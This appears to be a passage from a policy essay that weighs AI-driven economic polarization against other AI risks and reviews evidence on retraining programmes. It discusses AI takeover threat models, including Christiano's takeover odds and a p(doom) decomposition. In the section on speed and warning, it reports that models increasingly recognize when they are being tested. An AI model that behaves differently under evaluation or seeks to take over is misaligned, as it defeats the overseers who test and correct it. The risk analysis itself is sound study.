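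For this to work, the job losses would have to come quickly. Sterri and Skjelbred expect that if the losses were gradual, politicians would calm people with small concessions and many workers would blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. American data to late 2026 show slow hiring and few extra layoffs, which looks more like the gradual pattern. But Sterri and Skjelbred accept that fear of future losses could be enough. That fear is already common. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) found that 65 per cent of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while 18 per cent expected it to increase them.

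Workers would also have to unite across borders, because a ban in one country could move the research to another. Such unity broke down in August 1914, when most of Europe's socialist parties supported their own governments despite having pledged to work together against war. American workers might similarly oppose a ban if they thought China would break it.

Automation must also spread before AI becomes dangerous enough to threaten humanity. Sterri and Skjelbred think it probably will, because investors will stop paying for more powerful models unless companies can sell products that do valuable work. But 80,000 Hours describes how AI systems could first automate AI research, with each generation helping to build a better one. Very dangerous systems might then exist before most offices had changed much.

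Finally, angry workers would have to demand a ban on research, not just protection for their own jobs. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, fears a procession of self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate. A law requiring a human driver in every truck would protect his job without restricting advanced AI research. A ban on that research would not remove self-driving trucks that companies had already built.

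The proposal implies that, if workers must suffer before they will act, campaigners for a ban should allow automation to go ahead, or even speed it up, and oppose measures such as a basic income that would reduce the harm to workers. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that this is "ethically dubious". They also note that people who had done nothing to prevent job losses would struggle to lead a protest against those losses. Unrest could also bring authoritarian governments to power, which would make an international agreement less likely.

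The invented numbers from earlier show how likely a ban would have to be for division to lower the overall risk. Suppose polarization raises the chance of catastrophe from 5 to 6 per cent if no ban follows, but a ban would lower it to 2 per cent. If q is the chance that polarization leads to a ban, the risk in a divided world, in per cent, is

2q + 6(1 − q)

This is below 5 only if q is more than 25 per cent. For a weaker ban that reduced the risk only to 4 per cent, q would need to be more than 50 per cent.

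### What anger about AI has produced so far

Americans increasingly want the government to regulate AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66 per cent, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, wanted more regulation in October 2026, up six points since December 2025. Concern about the speed of AI has been steadier. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that 63 per cent thought it was moving too fast in February, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports 64 per cent in late September, although the two polls offered different answer choices.

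Concern about jobs is part of the reason people want AI restricted. In March 2026 CBS News found that people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely than others to want the government to restrict it. But RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a poll in which 29 per cent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24 per cent named blackouts and only 21 per cent named job losses. Data centres also became a prominent issue in major races before the 2026 midterm elections. People angry about electricity bills can stop a data centre in their town, but the company may build it in another.

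Support for regulation is also much weaker than the support a ban would need. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. According to Navigator Research, they also consider AI less urgent than inflation and the economy. Neither party clearly stands to gain from the issue, since Labow reports that 39 per cent of adults trusted neither to handle AI well, and those who chose a party split almost evenly.

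When workers have won protection from machines, it has usually covered their own jobs. American dockworkers struck for three days in October 2024 and later won a contract that bars fully automated port terminals. Trump publicly supported them, but as president he has opposed slowing AI development in general.

California shows that safety rules can also advance separately from job protection. In 2023 and 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed bills that would have required human drivers in heavy self-driving trucks, as the Teamsters union had demanded. In 2025 he signed a law that requires large developers of advanced AI to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. That law responded mainly to fears about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

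Anger about jobs has added to a general demand for regulation and sometimes helped particular groups of workers, but there is little sign that it has led to limits on the most advanced AI. In 2026 some leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown, as concern grew that powerful models could escape human control. A broader alliance is still possible, because about as many Americans want the government to keep AI under human control as want it to protect workers. A sharp rise in layoffs could bring the two demands together. But this evidence is almost entirely American, and an international ban would also need support in China.

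### What would make this risk factor special

Almost any social problem could count as a risk factor, so the label alone does not justify treating a problem as an existential concern. Traffic jams, for example, might delay an official on the way to an emergency meeting, and poor schools might produce fewer virologists.

The size of the added risk is a better test. In *The Precipice*, Ord guesses that war between great powers contributes more than one percentage point to existential risk this century, which is more than most of the direct dangers in the book contribute. Nobody has a comparably well-supported figure for economic division. If division added 0.4 points, as in the invented example, it would deserve serious attention. If division in that example raised the other risk from 5 per cent to only 5.01 per cent, it would add 0.004 points, and preventing the other catastrophe directly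 would probably be a better use of effort.

One reason to expect AI-driven division to matter more than most social problems is that it could occur when AI is most dangerous. Suppose a country will be deeply divided for ten of the next fifty years, and dangerous AI will pose its greatest threat for ten of those fifty years. If the two periods were unrelated, they would overlap by two years on average. If rapid progress in AI caused both, they could overlap for all ten. The division would also affect the United States and other countries with leading AI companies, whose governments would have to respond first to dangerous AI.

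Economic division could also weaken several defences at once. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg divide humanity's protection against extinction into preventing disasters, responding before they spread, and surviving those that do. If each defence fails one time in five, all three fail 0.8 per cent of the time. If one defence instead fails one time in four, the figure rises to 1 per cent, and if all three do, it rises to nearly 1.6 per cent. Attacks could become harder to prevent if more angry people could be recruited to carry them out, distrust could slow the response, and poverty could leave people less able to survive. A government that shared AI's gains widely could reduce all three effects, even if automation continued at the same speed.

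## How the risk compares with other AI risks

Calling economic division one of AI's gravest dangers means ranking it against other risks, mainly an AI takeover, a pandemic started with an engineered virus, a cyberattack on vital services, and a seizure of power by a small group that controls advanced AI. The evidence across these risks is very uneven, since unemployment statistics go back a century but nobody has ever observed an AI takeover.

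### Where lists of AI risks put lost jobs

Researchers who list catastrophic AI risks rarely treat job losses as a separate category. In 2025 Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* examined six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. It includes job losses under gradual loss of control, as the event through which capable AI leads people to lose their autonomy. Chin also gives mass unemployment as an example of a direct effect of AI, and says its indirect effects, such as political instability, receive too little study.

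Chin chose to list weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control because AI companies already test their models for the relevant abilities. A company can test whether a model helps people make a virus, but no test of a single model can show whether the labour market will polarize. The absence of job losses from such lists is therefore weak evidence that job losses are harmless.

An influential earlier list, by Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors (2023), divided AI risks into four categories: malicious use, an AI race, organizational failures and rogue AIs. It treated mass unemployment and growing dependence on machines as results of the race between companies.

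*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter on labour markets and classes job losses as a systemic risk, meaning one that arises from the widespread use of AI rather than from misuse or malfunction. The chapter covers lower wages, lost jobs and wider inequality, but not mass deaths or the loss of political power. The chapter on loss of control mentions that some experts take the possibility of human marginalization or extinction seriously, but it concentrates on AI systems that actively undermine human control. Both chapters largely omit the argument that people could lose power because nobody needs their work.

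### Expert surveys

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is the most direct attempt to compare these risks on one scale. In late 2025 its experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Assuming that governments and companies took cost-effective precautions, the average estimate was 12 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, 11 for inequality and unemployment, 11 for centralized power and 9 for AI that pursues its own goals. Without new precautions, the average was 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, 18 for centralized power and about 17 for AI that pursues its own goals.

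The study defines catastrophe very broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to rights and democracy. One participant pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a $100,000 salary for a year would meet the threshold, even if society as a whole was flourishing. The similar figures for job losses, weapons and rogue AI therefore suggest that very costly job losses are about as likely as the other harms, but not that they would be as severe.

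The categories also overlap. "Power centralization" includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which is close to economic polarization. Experts estimated only the risks they knew about, so 66 were eligible to judge inequality and unemployment and 125 to judge misaligned AI. When all the experts could choose up to three main concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27 per cent and centralized power second with 24 per cent. Inequality and unemployment did not make the top five.

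In 2023 Katja Grace and co-authors asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the same survey, 71 per cent said that AI worsening economic inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73 per cent said the same about dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses. The extinction question did not specify how people would be disempowered, so these estimates may already include the risk that people lose power because they lose work.

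*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Estimates also depend on who is asked. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean estimate of about 50 per cent before the event began. When researchers asked 241 language models, almost all named loss of control as the most likely cause, but their answers do not settle the matter because the models learned from what people had already written.

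### Takeover estimates in late 2026

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In his definition, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), AI systems with goals of their own would "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who organizes the lectures, was similarly bleak.

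Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). He put it near 50 per cent over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he also gave a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year unless progress slows. If the two one-year estimates rest on the same assumptions, they imply that such a system would take over in about three cases out of ten.

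Christiano knows the technology well, but his figures are individual judgements that no model or historical record can confirm. Informed opinion also varies widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists estimates of the probability of AI-caused extinction that run from zero, for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to almost 100 per cent, for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. It also reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus put the probability at about 8 per cent by 2100, as of February 2025.

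### Five dangers side by side

The table describes each danger in words because the available numbers measure different things.

| | Economic polarization | AI takeover | Engineered pandemic | Cyberattack | Seizure of power by a small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Severe division plausible, catastrophe from it much less so | Disputed, from almost none to almost certain | Low, but AI may raise it | Attacks certain, catastrophic ones unlikely | Unknown |
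| Worst plausible outcome | Most people permanently powerless | Extinction | Billions of deaths | Long blackouts and many deaths | Permanent dictatorship |
| Speed | Years to decades | Days to years | Weeks to months | Minutes to days | Hours to years |
| Warning | Good for lost jobs, poor for lost power | Poor | Poor before release, better afterwards | Many smaller attacks | Often poor |
| Reversibility | Good early, perhaps none later | Little or none | Survivors could rebuild | Good | Depends on whether rulers need people |
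| Existing effort | Large on jobs, small on catastrophe | Growing but immature | Substantial but incomplete | Very large | Old safeguards, few designed for AI |

**Likelihood.** Foster puts the chance of mass unemployment at 30 to 50 per cent, but most countries that have had mass unemployment have avoided catastrophe. Toby Ord guessed in 2020 that engineered pandemics have a one-in-thirty chance of causing existential catastrophe this century, compared with one in ten for AI with the wrong goals. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, though no cyberattack is known to have killed people on a large scale. The experts' 18 per cent covers so much besides coups that it can't be used to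 estimate the chance of a seizure of power.

**Worst plausible outcome.** Polarization could become existential if it left most people permanently without power. A small group that seized control could do this more directly, and a takeover could also kill everyone. The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 50 million people, and a virus designed to be deadlier could kill billions, although isolated communities would make extinction less likely. A cyberattack that shut off electricity and water for months could also kill many people, but the survivors would keep the knowledge and most of the equipment needed to recover.

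**Speed and warning.** Labour statistics appear every month, so governments would see mass job losses coming even if they argued about the cause. No comparable statistic tracks how much rulers depend on their citizens. An engineered virus might spread unnoticed for weeks before hospitals raised the alarm. A cyberattack can spread within hours, but frequent smaller attacks show defenders where they are weak. Warning of a takeover is less reliable because, according to Bengio and colleagues, models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and dangerous abilities could go undetected. Using evidence that ended in December 2025, they judged in February 2026 that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control, and Christiano's warning came only nine months later.

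**Reversibility.** Polarization is easy to reverse while employers and governments still need people, but it could become as permanent as a takeover if that need ended. The shipping company Maersk rebuilt its computer network in about ten days after the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, and societies have recovered from terrible epidemics. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A seizure of power lies between these cases. Chin compares a sudden takeover to Chile's coup of September 1973, though the coup is an even closer precedent for a seizure of power by people. The military then ruled Chile for 17 years. Its dictator, Augusto Pinochet, left office after losing a referendum he had expected to win, but a ruler with obedient AI might never need to hold one.

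**Existing effort.** Businesses and governments spend roughly $200 billion a year on computer security. Vaccine research and disease monitoring protect against engineered viruses as well as natural ones, but many countries do not require companies that make DNA to check what customers order. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of advanced AI in 2025, but researchers cannot reliably make these systems pursue the intended goals. Courts, elections and divided military command protect against coups, but these protections depend on a plotter needing many human accomplices. Finance ministries, central banks and universities study jobs, but very few people study how job losses could lead to permanent disempowerment.

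### Equal expected deaths

*Labor Participation is an Alignment Risk* offers a numerical reason to give unemployment equal attention. Foster argues that a 50 per cent chance of 50 million deaths in the near term deserves at least as much attention as a 0.5 per cent chance of 5 billion deaths later. Multiplying each probability by the number of deaths gives 25 million in both cases:

0.5 × 50 million = 0.005 × 5 billion = 25 million

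The arithmetic is right, but the tie depends entirely on the inputs. The next table replaces them with other reasonable figures.

| Inputs | Expected deaths from unemployment | Expected deaths from an AI disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Foster's figures | 50% × 50 million = 25 million | 0.5% × 5 billion = 25 million |
| High unemployment in rich countries only; the researchers' median of 5% | 50% × 4 million = 2 million | 5% × 5 billion = 250 million |
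| 30% unemployment worldwide; a sceptic's 0.05% | 50% × 34 million = 17 million | 0.05% × 5 billion = 2.5 million |

The figures of 4 million and 34 million are the upper estimates based on displaced workers in Pennsylvania, counted as deaths at age 40. The AI disaster is 125 times worse than unemployment with the second row's inputs, but unemployment is about seven times worse with the third row's. The third row favours Foster's case, because its 50 per cent chance of 30 per cent unemployment worldwide is far higher than the evidence supports.

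Foster gets the 0.5 per cent figure from a rule of thumb that a major AI catastrophe, one that kills hundreds of thousands or millions, is about ten times less likely than mass unemployment, and that extinction is about ten times less likely again. Foster suspects that most researchers would accept this ranking, but it compares a possible cause of catastrophe with catastrophic outcomes. Mass unemployment would be a catastrophe only if enough people died or lost their freedom because of it, and the estimate of a 50 per cent chance of 50 million deaths depends on assuming that they would.

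Foster's argument was stronger when an AI takeover seemed distant, because a distant danger leaves more time to find solutions. But if Christiano is right, a takeover could come within three years, well before unemployment could kill tens of millions of people.

The comparison depends even more on how much weight future generations deserve than on these inputs. The world has about 8 billion people, so 5 billion deaths would leave survivors who could rebuild, while extinction would also prevent every later life. On Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, a 0.5 per cent chance of extinction means an expected loss of 50 trillion lives, 2 million times the 25 million deaths from polarization. This difference is irrelevant to someone who cares only about people alive today. For anyone who also cares about future people, early deaths from unemployment can never be as bad as extinction, so the case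 for ranking polarization highly must rest on permanent disempowerment.

### How a long chain shrinks a risk

Permanent disempowerment through polarization requires several things to go wrong in turn. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI has a 50 per cent chance of displacing workers on a massive scale. If it does, there is a 20 per cent chance that governments fail to share the gains. That failure has a 5 per cent chance of letting a small elite end democracy in the leading countries, and the elite's rule has a 10 per cent chance of becoming permanent:

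0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 0.05 per cent

A likely first step can therefore lead to a very unlikely catastrophe. But multiplying average probabilities in this way gives the wrong answer when the steps share a cause. Suppose that in one-fifth of the futures with mass displacement, machines can also replace soldiers and officials. In those futures the last three steps have chances of 80, 25 and 50 per cent, and in all others they have chances of 5, 0 and 0 per cent. The averages are still 20, 5 and 10 per cent, but the chance of permanent disempowerment is now

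0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1 per cent

This is twenty times as high, because the same machines make all the later steps likely together.

Several routes to the same outcome also raise the total risk. Three independent routes of 0.05 per cent each would add up to almost 0.15 per cent. Routes that share a cause would add less, because they would occur together more often. The indirect route could be larger than any of these. In the earlier invented example, polarization added 0.4 percentage points to the chance of some other catastrophe, eight times the 0.05 per cent of the direct chain.

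A fair comparison must divide the rival danger into steps as well. Growiec and Prettner do this for an AI takeover:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all valuable work arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over decisions, and p₃ the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing. The second term covers AI that starts with good goals, and p₄ is the chance that such AI cannot correct them when circumstances change. With invented values of 80, 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the two terms are 12 and 5.6 per cent, for a total of 17.6 per cent. This exceeds the result for polarization mainly because no step is very unlikely. A sceptic who put p₂ at 1 per cent would get a total of about 0.35 per cent.

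AI takeover and gradual disempowerment overlap. Growiec and Prettner count it as a takeover if people voluntarily hand decisions to AI under competitive pressure, which is also how gradual disempowerment would begin. Adding the probability of gradual disempowerment to their probability of takeover would count some futures twice.

### What economists would pay to avoid extinction

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much economic growth would justify the risk of extinction. Suppose that a life of abundance is worth 20 per cent more than life today, and that extinction is worth nothing. Developing the AI is then worthwhile only if

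(1 − p) × 1.2 > 1

which means that p, the chance of extinction, must be below about 17 per cent. More wealth would justify a bigger gamble only if people kept gaining from it without limit. Growiec and Prettner find that, under realistic attitudes to risk, society should pay a great deal to make AI safer and in many cases should not build it at all. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

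Growiec and Prettner's model cannot show how that spending should compare with spending to reduce economic division, because it measures welfare by the consumption of a single representative person. For a given total output, welfare in the model is the same whether everyone shares AI's output equally or 1 per cent of people consume nearly all of it. The model also assumes that AI poses no existential risk unless it takes over. They acknowledge that this leaves out deliberate misuse by people. It also leaves out Carvalho's scenario, in which a human elite keeps AI under control and stops needing everyone else.

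### Does talk of extinction distract from economic harm?

Some critics think attention to extinction is itself harmful. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors objected to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that imagined future dangers drew attention away from what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers and concentrating power in a few hands. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) describes a similar view among advocates of "responsible development", who consider labour disruption and misinformation more urgent.

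The best direct test found no evidence that discussing extinction from AI distracts the public from AI's immediate harms, though the worry is reasonable because attention is limited. In experiments reported in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain news headlines about different AI risks. Headlines about extinction made people more worried about extinction but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more than extinction throughout. The experiments did not test whether the subject of extinction takes up ministers' time or the budgets of research funders, who have to choose between projects.

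Optimists and pessimists about AI also contradict each other less often on jobs than on extinction. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of the pairs about extinction but only 37 per cent of those about jobs, which suggests that many optimists and pessimists about jobs could both be right. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagreed about whether the gains will go to a few people, whether the labour market will recover without government help, and whether an economy that improves on average justifies the disruption.

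In both debates, most of the disagreement was about forecasts and cause and effect rather than values, so more evidence could help settle them, at least for listeners. But podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and in these conclusions, guests optimistic about jobs outnumbered pessimists by almost two to one.

### Is polarization a leading risk?

Severe economic division is arguably one of the most likely AI risks. Large-scale displacement of workers would follow from abilities that companies are openly trying to build, and it requires neither a malicious user nor an AI with the wrong goals. Hiring for some office jobs has already weakened, although the cause is disputed. A catastrophe caused by economic division seems much less likely, because it would require governments to fail repeatedly over many years.

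Even pessimistic estimates of deaths from unemployment are far below the death toll of a takeover or the worst engineered pandemic. Polarization could be as severe as a takeover only if it left most people permanently powerless. The danger would then be greatest when a small group no longer needed anyone else, and polarization would be hard to distinguish from a slow seizure of power.

Its claim to be neglected depends on which part of the problem someone means. Foster complains that AI safety forums publish only a few good posts a year on the economics of AI, but economists elsewhere produce a great deal of research on automation and jobs. The routes from job losses to permanent disempowerment receive far less attention, so one more researcher might achieve more there than on a larger risk that many people already study. Suppose 2,000 people work on a takeover risk of 10 per cent and 50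 people work on a disempowerment risk of 0.5 per cent. If progress becomes harder in proportion to the number of people already working on a problem, an extra person is worth

10 ÷ 2,000 = 0.005 on takeover and 0.5 ÷ 50 = 0.01 on disempowerment

and would do twice as much good on the smaller risk. If the disempowerment risk is only 0.05 per cent, as in the simple chain, the second figure falls to 0.001 and the extra person should work on takeover. The comparison also assumes that both risks are equally easy to reduce, which for polarization depends on what governments can do about lost work and concentrated wealth.

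## What retraining and other policies could do

Governments usually respond to job losses by paying for courses. Retraining teaches workers a new occupation, and upskilling teaches them new skills for the one they have. Good courses raise earnings, but public programmes have rarely delivered them to large numbers of people. Courses also don't change who owns AI or whether anyone needs human work, so addressing the disempowerment route requires other policies.

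### What ordinary training programmes achieve

*What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) combined 207 studies of programmes for unemployed and disadvantaged people. On average, training raised the share of participants with a job by 2.0 percentage points in the first year after the course, 6.6 points in the second and 6.7 points after that. The gains start small partly because people stop looking for work while they study. For comparison, American men with a two-year college degree are about 10 points more likely to have a job than men who stopped at high school.

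These averages may overstate the benefits of training, because only about one in eight of the training estimates came from randomized experiments. Across all types of programme, the effect in experiments shrank from 4.4 points in the first year to 0.5 after two years, while in other studies it grew from 0.9 to 11. But experiments more often test help with job hunting, whose benefits tend not to grow. When Card and colleagues allowed for such differences, experiments and other studies gave similar results. Effects were smaller for people under 25 and for older workers, which is discouraging if AI mainly keeps young people out of work.

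Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* describes an experiment that tested the main US federal programmes for job seekers. Between 2011 and 2013, researchers randomly assigned more than 34,000 people in 28 areas to three groups. The first could use only basic services such as job listings, the second also got personal help from staff, and the third could get funded training as well.

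The offer of funded training made no significant difference to earnings over 30 months. This result is inconclusive, because many people without the offer found another way to pay. Half of those with the offer enrolled in a course, compared with 41 per cent of those who had only staff help. With a gap of only nine percentage points, even training that raised a student's earnings by 15 per cent would raise the group's average earnings by only about 1.4 per cent, which is very hard to detect. More worryingly, only about four in ten people who trained for a particular occupation found a job in it.

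Personal help from staff had a clearer benefit, raising earnings by 7 per cent according to official records and 20 per cent according to surveys. Such help is also cheap. The programmes serve about 7 million people for about $1.8 billion, according to Mathematica, which is roughly $260 each.

Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962, is a closer model for helping people displaced by AI. It offered retraining and longer unemployment benefits to workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Government investigators decided which groups of workers qualified, and some investigators were more lenient than others. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2022), by the economist Benjamin Hyman, compares similar workers whose cases happened to go to lenient or strict investigators. Workers who got into the programme earned $50,000 more over ten years, but by the end of that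 period they no longer earned more per year than the others.

The conservative Heritage Foundation's critique, *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, cites four earlier evaluations that found the programme ineffective. Hyman's result is more convincing because it relies on the nearly random assignment of investigators, and the earlier evaluations had nothing as close to random to use. But $50,000 is small compared with what some workers lose. The Hamilton Project (2023) estimates that a typical worker displaced from a long-held job loses about $220,000 by retirement.

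The programme also failed to reach many of the workers it was meant to help, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). The programme has accepted no new groups of workers since July 2022, when its legal authority lapsed. A similar programme for workers displaced by AI would be harder to run, because investigators can check whether imports replaced a factory's products but cannot easily tell whether AI is why a firm stopped hiring. A scheme for laid-off workers would also not help graduates who never got a first job.

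### Courses that employers help to design

The best results come from sectoral programmes, which train low-wage workers for particular jobs in an industry where local employers are hiring. In 2022 Lawrence Katz and three co-authors reviewed randomized trials of several such programmes. Earnings rose by more than a tenth in each and by about a third in the best, mostly because people got better-paid jobs, not because more of them worked. At Year Up, for instance, young adults spend six months in class and six months as interns. Their earnings were about $7,000 a year higher for several years afterwards.

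Employers tell these programmes which skills they are short of, and they come to trust the certificates. Staff also help students with problems such as transport and childcare. The programmes also select their students. WorkAdvance, which ran in New York, Ohio and Oklahoma, accepted only about one applicant in five. Researchers randomized people who had already passed the screening, so the selection does not bias the trials, but the trials cannot show what the same course would do for the applicants who were turned away.

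Finding internships is a bigger obstacle to expanding such programmes than money. Year Up costs about $28,000 per student, and employers cover more than half of that by paying for interns. Training ten million people at that price would cost $280 billion, or about 1 per cent of America's annual GDP. Employers would also have to provide ten million internships, which would be especially difficult if AI had reduced their need for beginners.

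A large programme might also help its students at other people's expense. Bruno Crépon and co-authors tested this in France by varying the share of young, educated job seekers in each area who got intensive help finding work. Those who got help found jobs faster, but partly by taking jobs that others would have got, and this happened most where jobs were scarce. If 100 people compete for 80 jobs, a course can change which 20 miss out, but fewer people miss out only if employers create jobs for the new skills.

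### Retraining people whose jobs are exposed to AI

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on AI. It compares about 108,000 people who took federally funded courses between 2012 and 2023 with similar people who got only help with job hunting. Among cashiers, office clerks, customer service staff and others whose jobs were exposed to AI, those who trained earned about $1,470, or 14 per cent, more per quarter. Those who trained for another highly exposed job gained 29 per cent less.

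A newer version of *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* adds data for 2024. The earnings gain from retraining for workers from AI-exposed jobs rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24, mainly because they moved into less exposed occupations. So far, retraining has mostly helped these workers leave AI-exposed work rather than work with AI.

These gains may be overstated. Caseworkers decide who gets a course, and they may pick the people most likely to succeed. The study also covers earnings for only nine months after the course, and the largest gains came when employers were unusually short of staff. Card and colleagues, by contrast, found that programmes work better in recessions, but they also found the best results when people enrolled in a slump and finished after the economy had recovered, so the two findings may be compatible. Workers displaced by AI might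 finish a course and find that demand for their work had not recovered.

Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, are less optimistic about the same federal system. They analysed 23 million records from 2017 to 2023 and found that only about 5 per cent of participants got any training. Where the records included enough detail, 27 per cent of people returned to their old occupation and 45 per cent to their old industry. Jacobs and Canedy scored each person's change in pay and in routine work on a scale from −1 to 1, and the median was 0.01. Employer-led programmes, especially apprenticeships, did best, but these make up only about 2 per cent of the training.

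Most people in those records took no course, so the low scores do not contradict the gains Hyman and colleagues found among trainees. They do show how little training the system provides. It pays for about 200,000 training vouchers a year for $500 million, or $2,500 each. Holders must choose among more than 75,000 courses without comparable information on results. Jacobs and Canedy also cite an estimate that about 40 per cent of participants end up in low-paid support jobs such as nursing assistant.

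Many workers could change jobs without a public retraining course. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* ranks occupations by how well their workers could cope with losing a job. Of the 34.7 million Americans in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI, 23.9 million are better placed to cope than the median worker. This is reassuring about partial automation, but being able to change jobs helps little if AI has also taken over the jobs these workers would move into.

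### What governments offer now

Singapore has one of the most generous public schemes. Its SkillsFuture programme gave every citizen aged 40 or over a credit of 4,000 Singapore dollars in 2024, and since 2025 it has paid people in that age group up to 3,000 Singapore dollars a month while they study full time. About 555,000 people took courses with SkillsFuture support in 2024, up from 520,000 the year before.

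Britain aims to reach more people with much shorter courses. In January 2026 the government raised its 2030 target for workers trained to use AI from 7.5 million to 10 million. It said that people had taken about a million courses since the previous June, but some of these last less than 20 minutes. A course that short may be enough to show an office worker how to draft a letter with a chatbot, but not to prepare someone for a new occupation.

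The European Commission launched its Union of Skills plan in March 2025. The plan aims for 60 per cent of adults to take part in training every year by 2030, up from just under 40 per cent in 2022. EU member countries must pay most of the cost of meeting its goals. The plan also includes a trial "skills guarantee" to retrain workers whose employers are restructuring or whose jobs are at risk.

In the United States, President Trump ordered officials in April 2025 to plan for more than a million new apprentices a year. Since July 2026, federal Pell Grants, which help people on low incomes pay for college, have also covered job-related courses as short as eight weeks. A course qualifies only if at least 70 per cent of its students finish it and at least 70 per cent of those who finish find work. This is a stricter test than counting enrolments, though a course could pass it by admitting only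 people who would have found work anyway.

RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, whose November 2026 report estimated how many white-collar jobs are missing, also warn that young people could lose the chance to gain experience if AI does the routine work that beginners used to do. Irwin and Brown report that, in industries where AI is widespread, the share of job advertisements that were for entry-level posts was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in the year to June 2026. Apprenticeships address this problem better than classroom courses because an apprentice starts with a job, but they depend on employers being willing to take on beginners.

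Most of these targets measure how many people take courses rather than what they earn afterwards. Britain could meet its target without anyone getting a better job. Courses in using AI might speed up displacement by letting firms manage with fewer people. The courses could still protect the workers who take them, if employers who cut staff keep the people who use AI best.

### What retraining could do about each route

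Retraining can help most with the breakdown route, as long as automation is partial. A displaced clerk who becomes an electrician has an income again and less reason to despair. Sullivan and von Wachter calculated that lost earnings explain half to three-quarters of the lasting extra deaths after job loss. If that is right, a course that restored a quarter of the lost earnings might prevent roughly 12 to 19 per cent of those deaths.

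Help with finding new work may also reduce anger. Yotam Margalit found that American counties that lost jobs to foreign competition turned against President Bush in the 2004 election, but less so where more of the affected workers had qualified for Trade Adjustment Assistance. The programme paid benefits as well as funding training, so training may not explain the whole difference. Retraining that fails could make people angrier, because they would have done what the government asked and still be out of work.

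Retraining could also make labour-market polarization less likely to worsen other catastrophic risks. If it kept more professionals in work, violent groups would have fewer potential recruits, and people with secure jobs might trust their government more in an emergency. Nobody has measured whether a training programme has either effect.

Retraining can do much less about disempowerment. It restores workers' bargaining power only if they can learn a better-paid task that machines cannot yet do, and under full automation almost no such tasks would exist.

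Even before that point, a course may prepare people for a job that AI takes next. Suppose a course costs C, including the wages a student gives up, and raises pay by G a year until AI takes over the new job. If the chance of that happening is h each year, the job lasts 1 ÷ h years on average, and the course pays off only if

G ÷ h > C

Hyman and colleagues found a gain of about $6,200 a year. At that rate, a $25,000 course pays off if h, the yearly chance that the gain ends, is below about 25 per cent. If h is 40 per cent, the student can expect to gain only $15,500 in total and would do better not to enrol. Short courses are safer in this respect but teach less.

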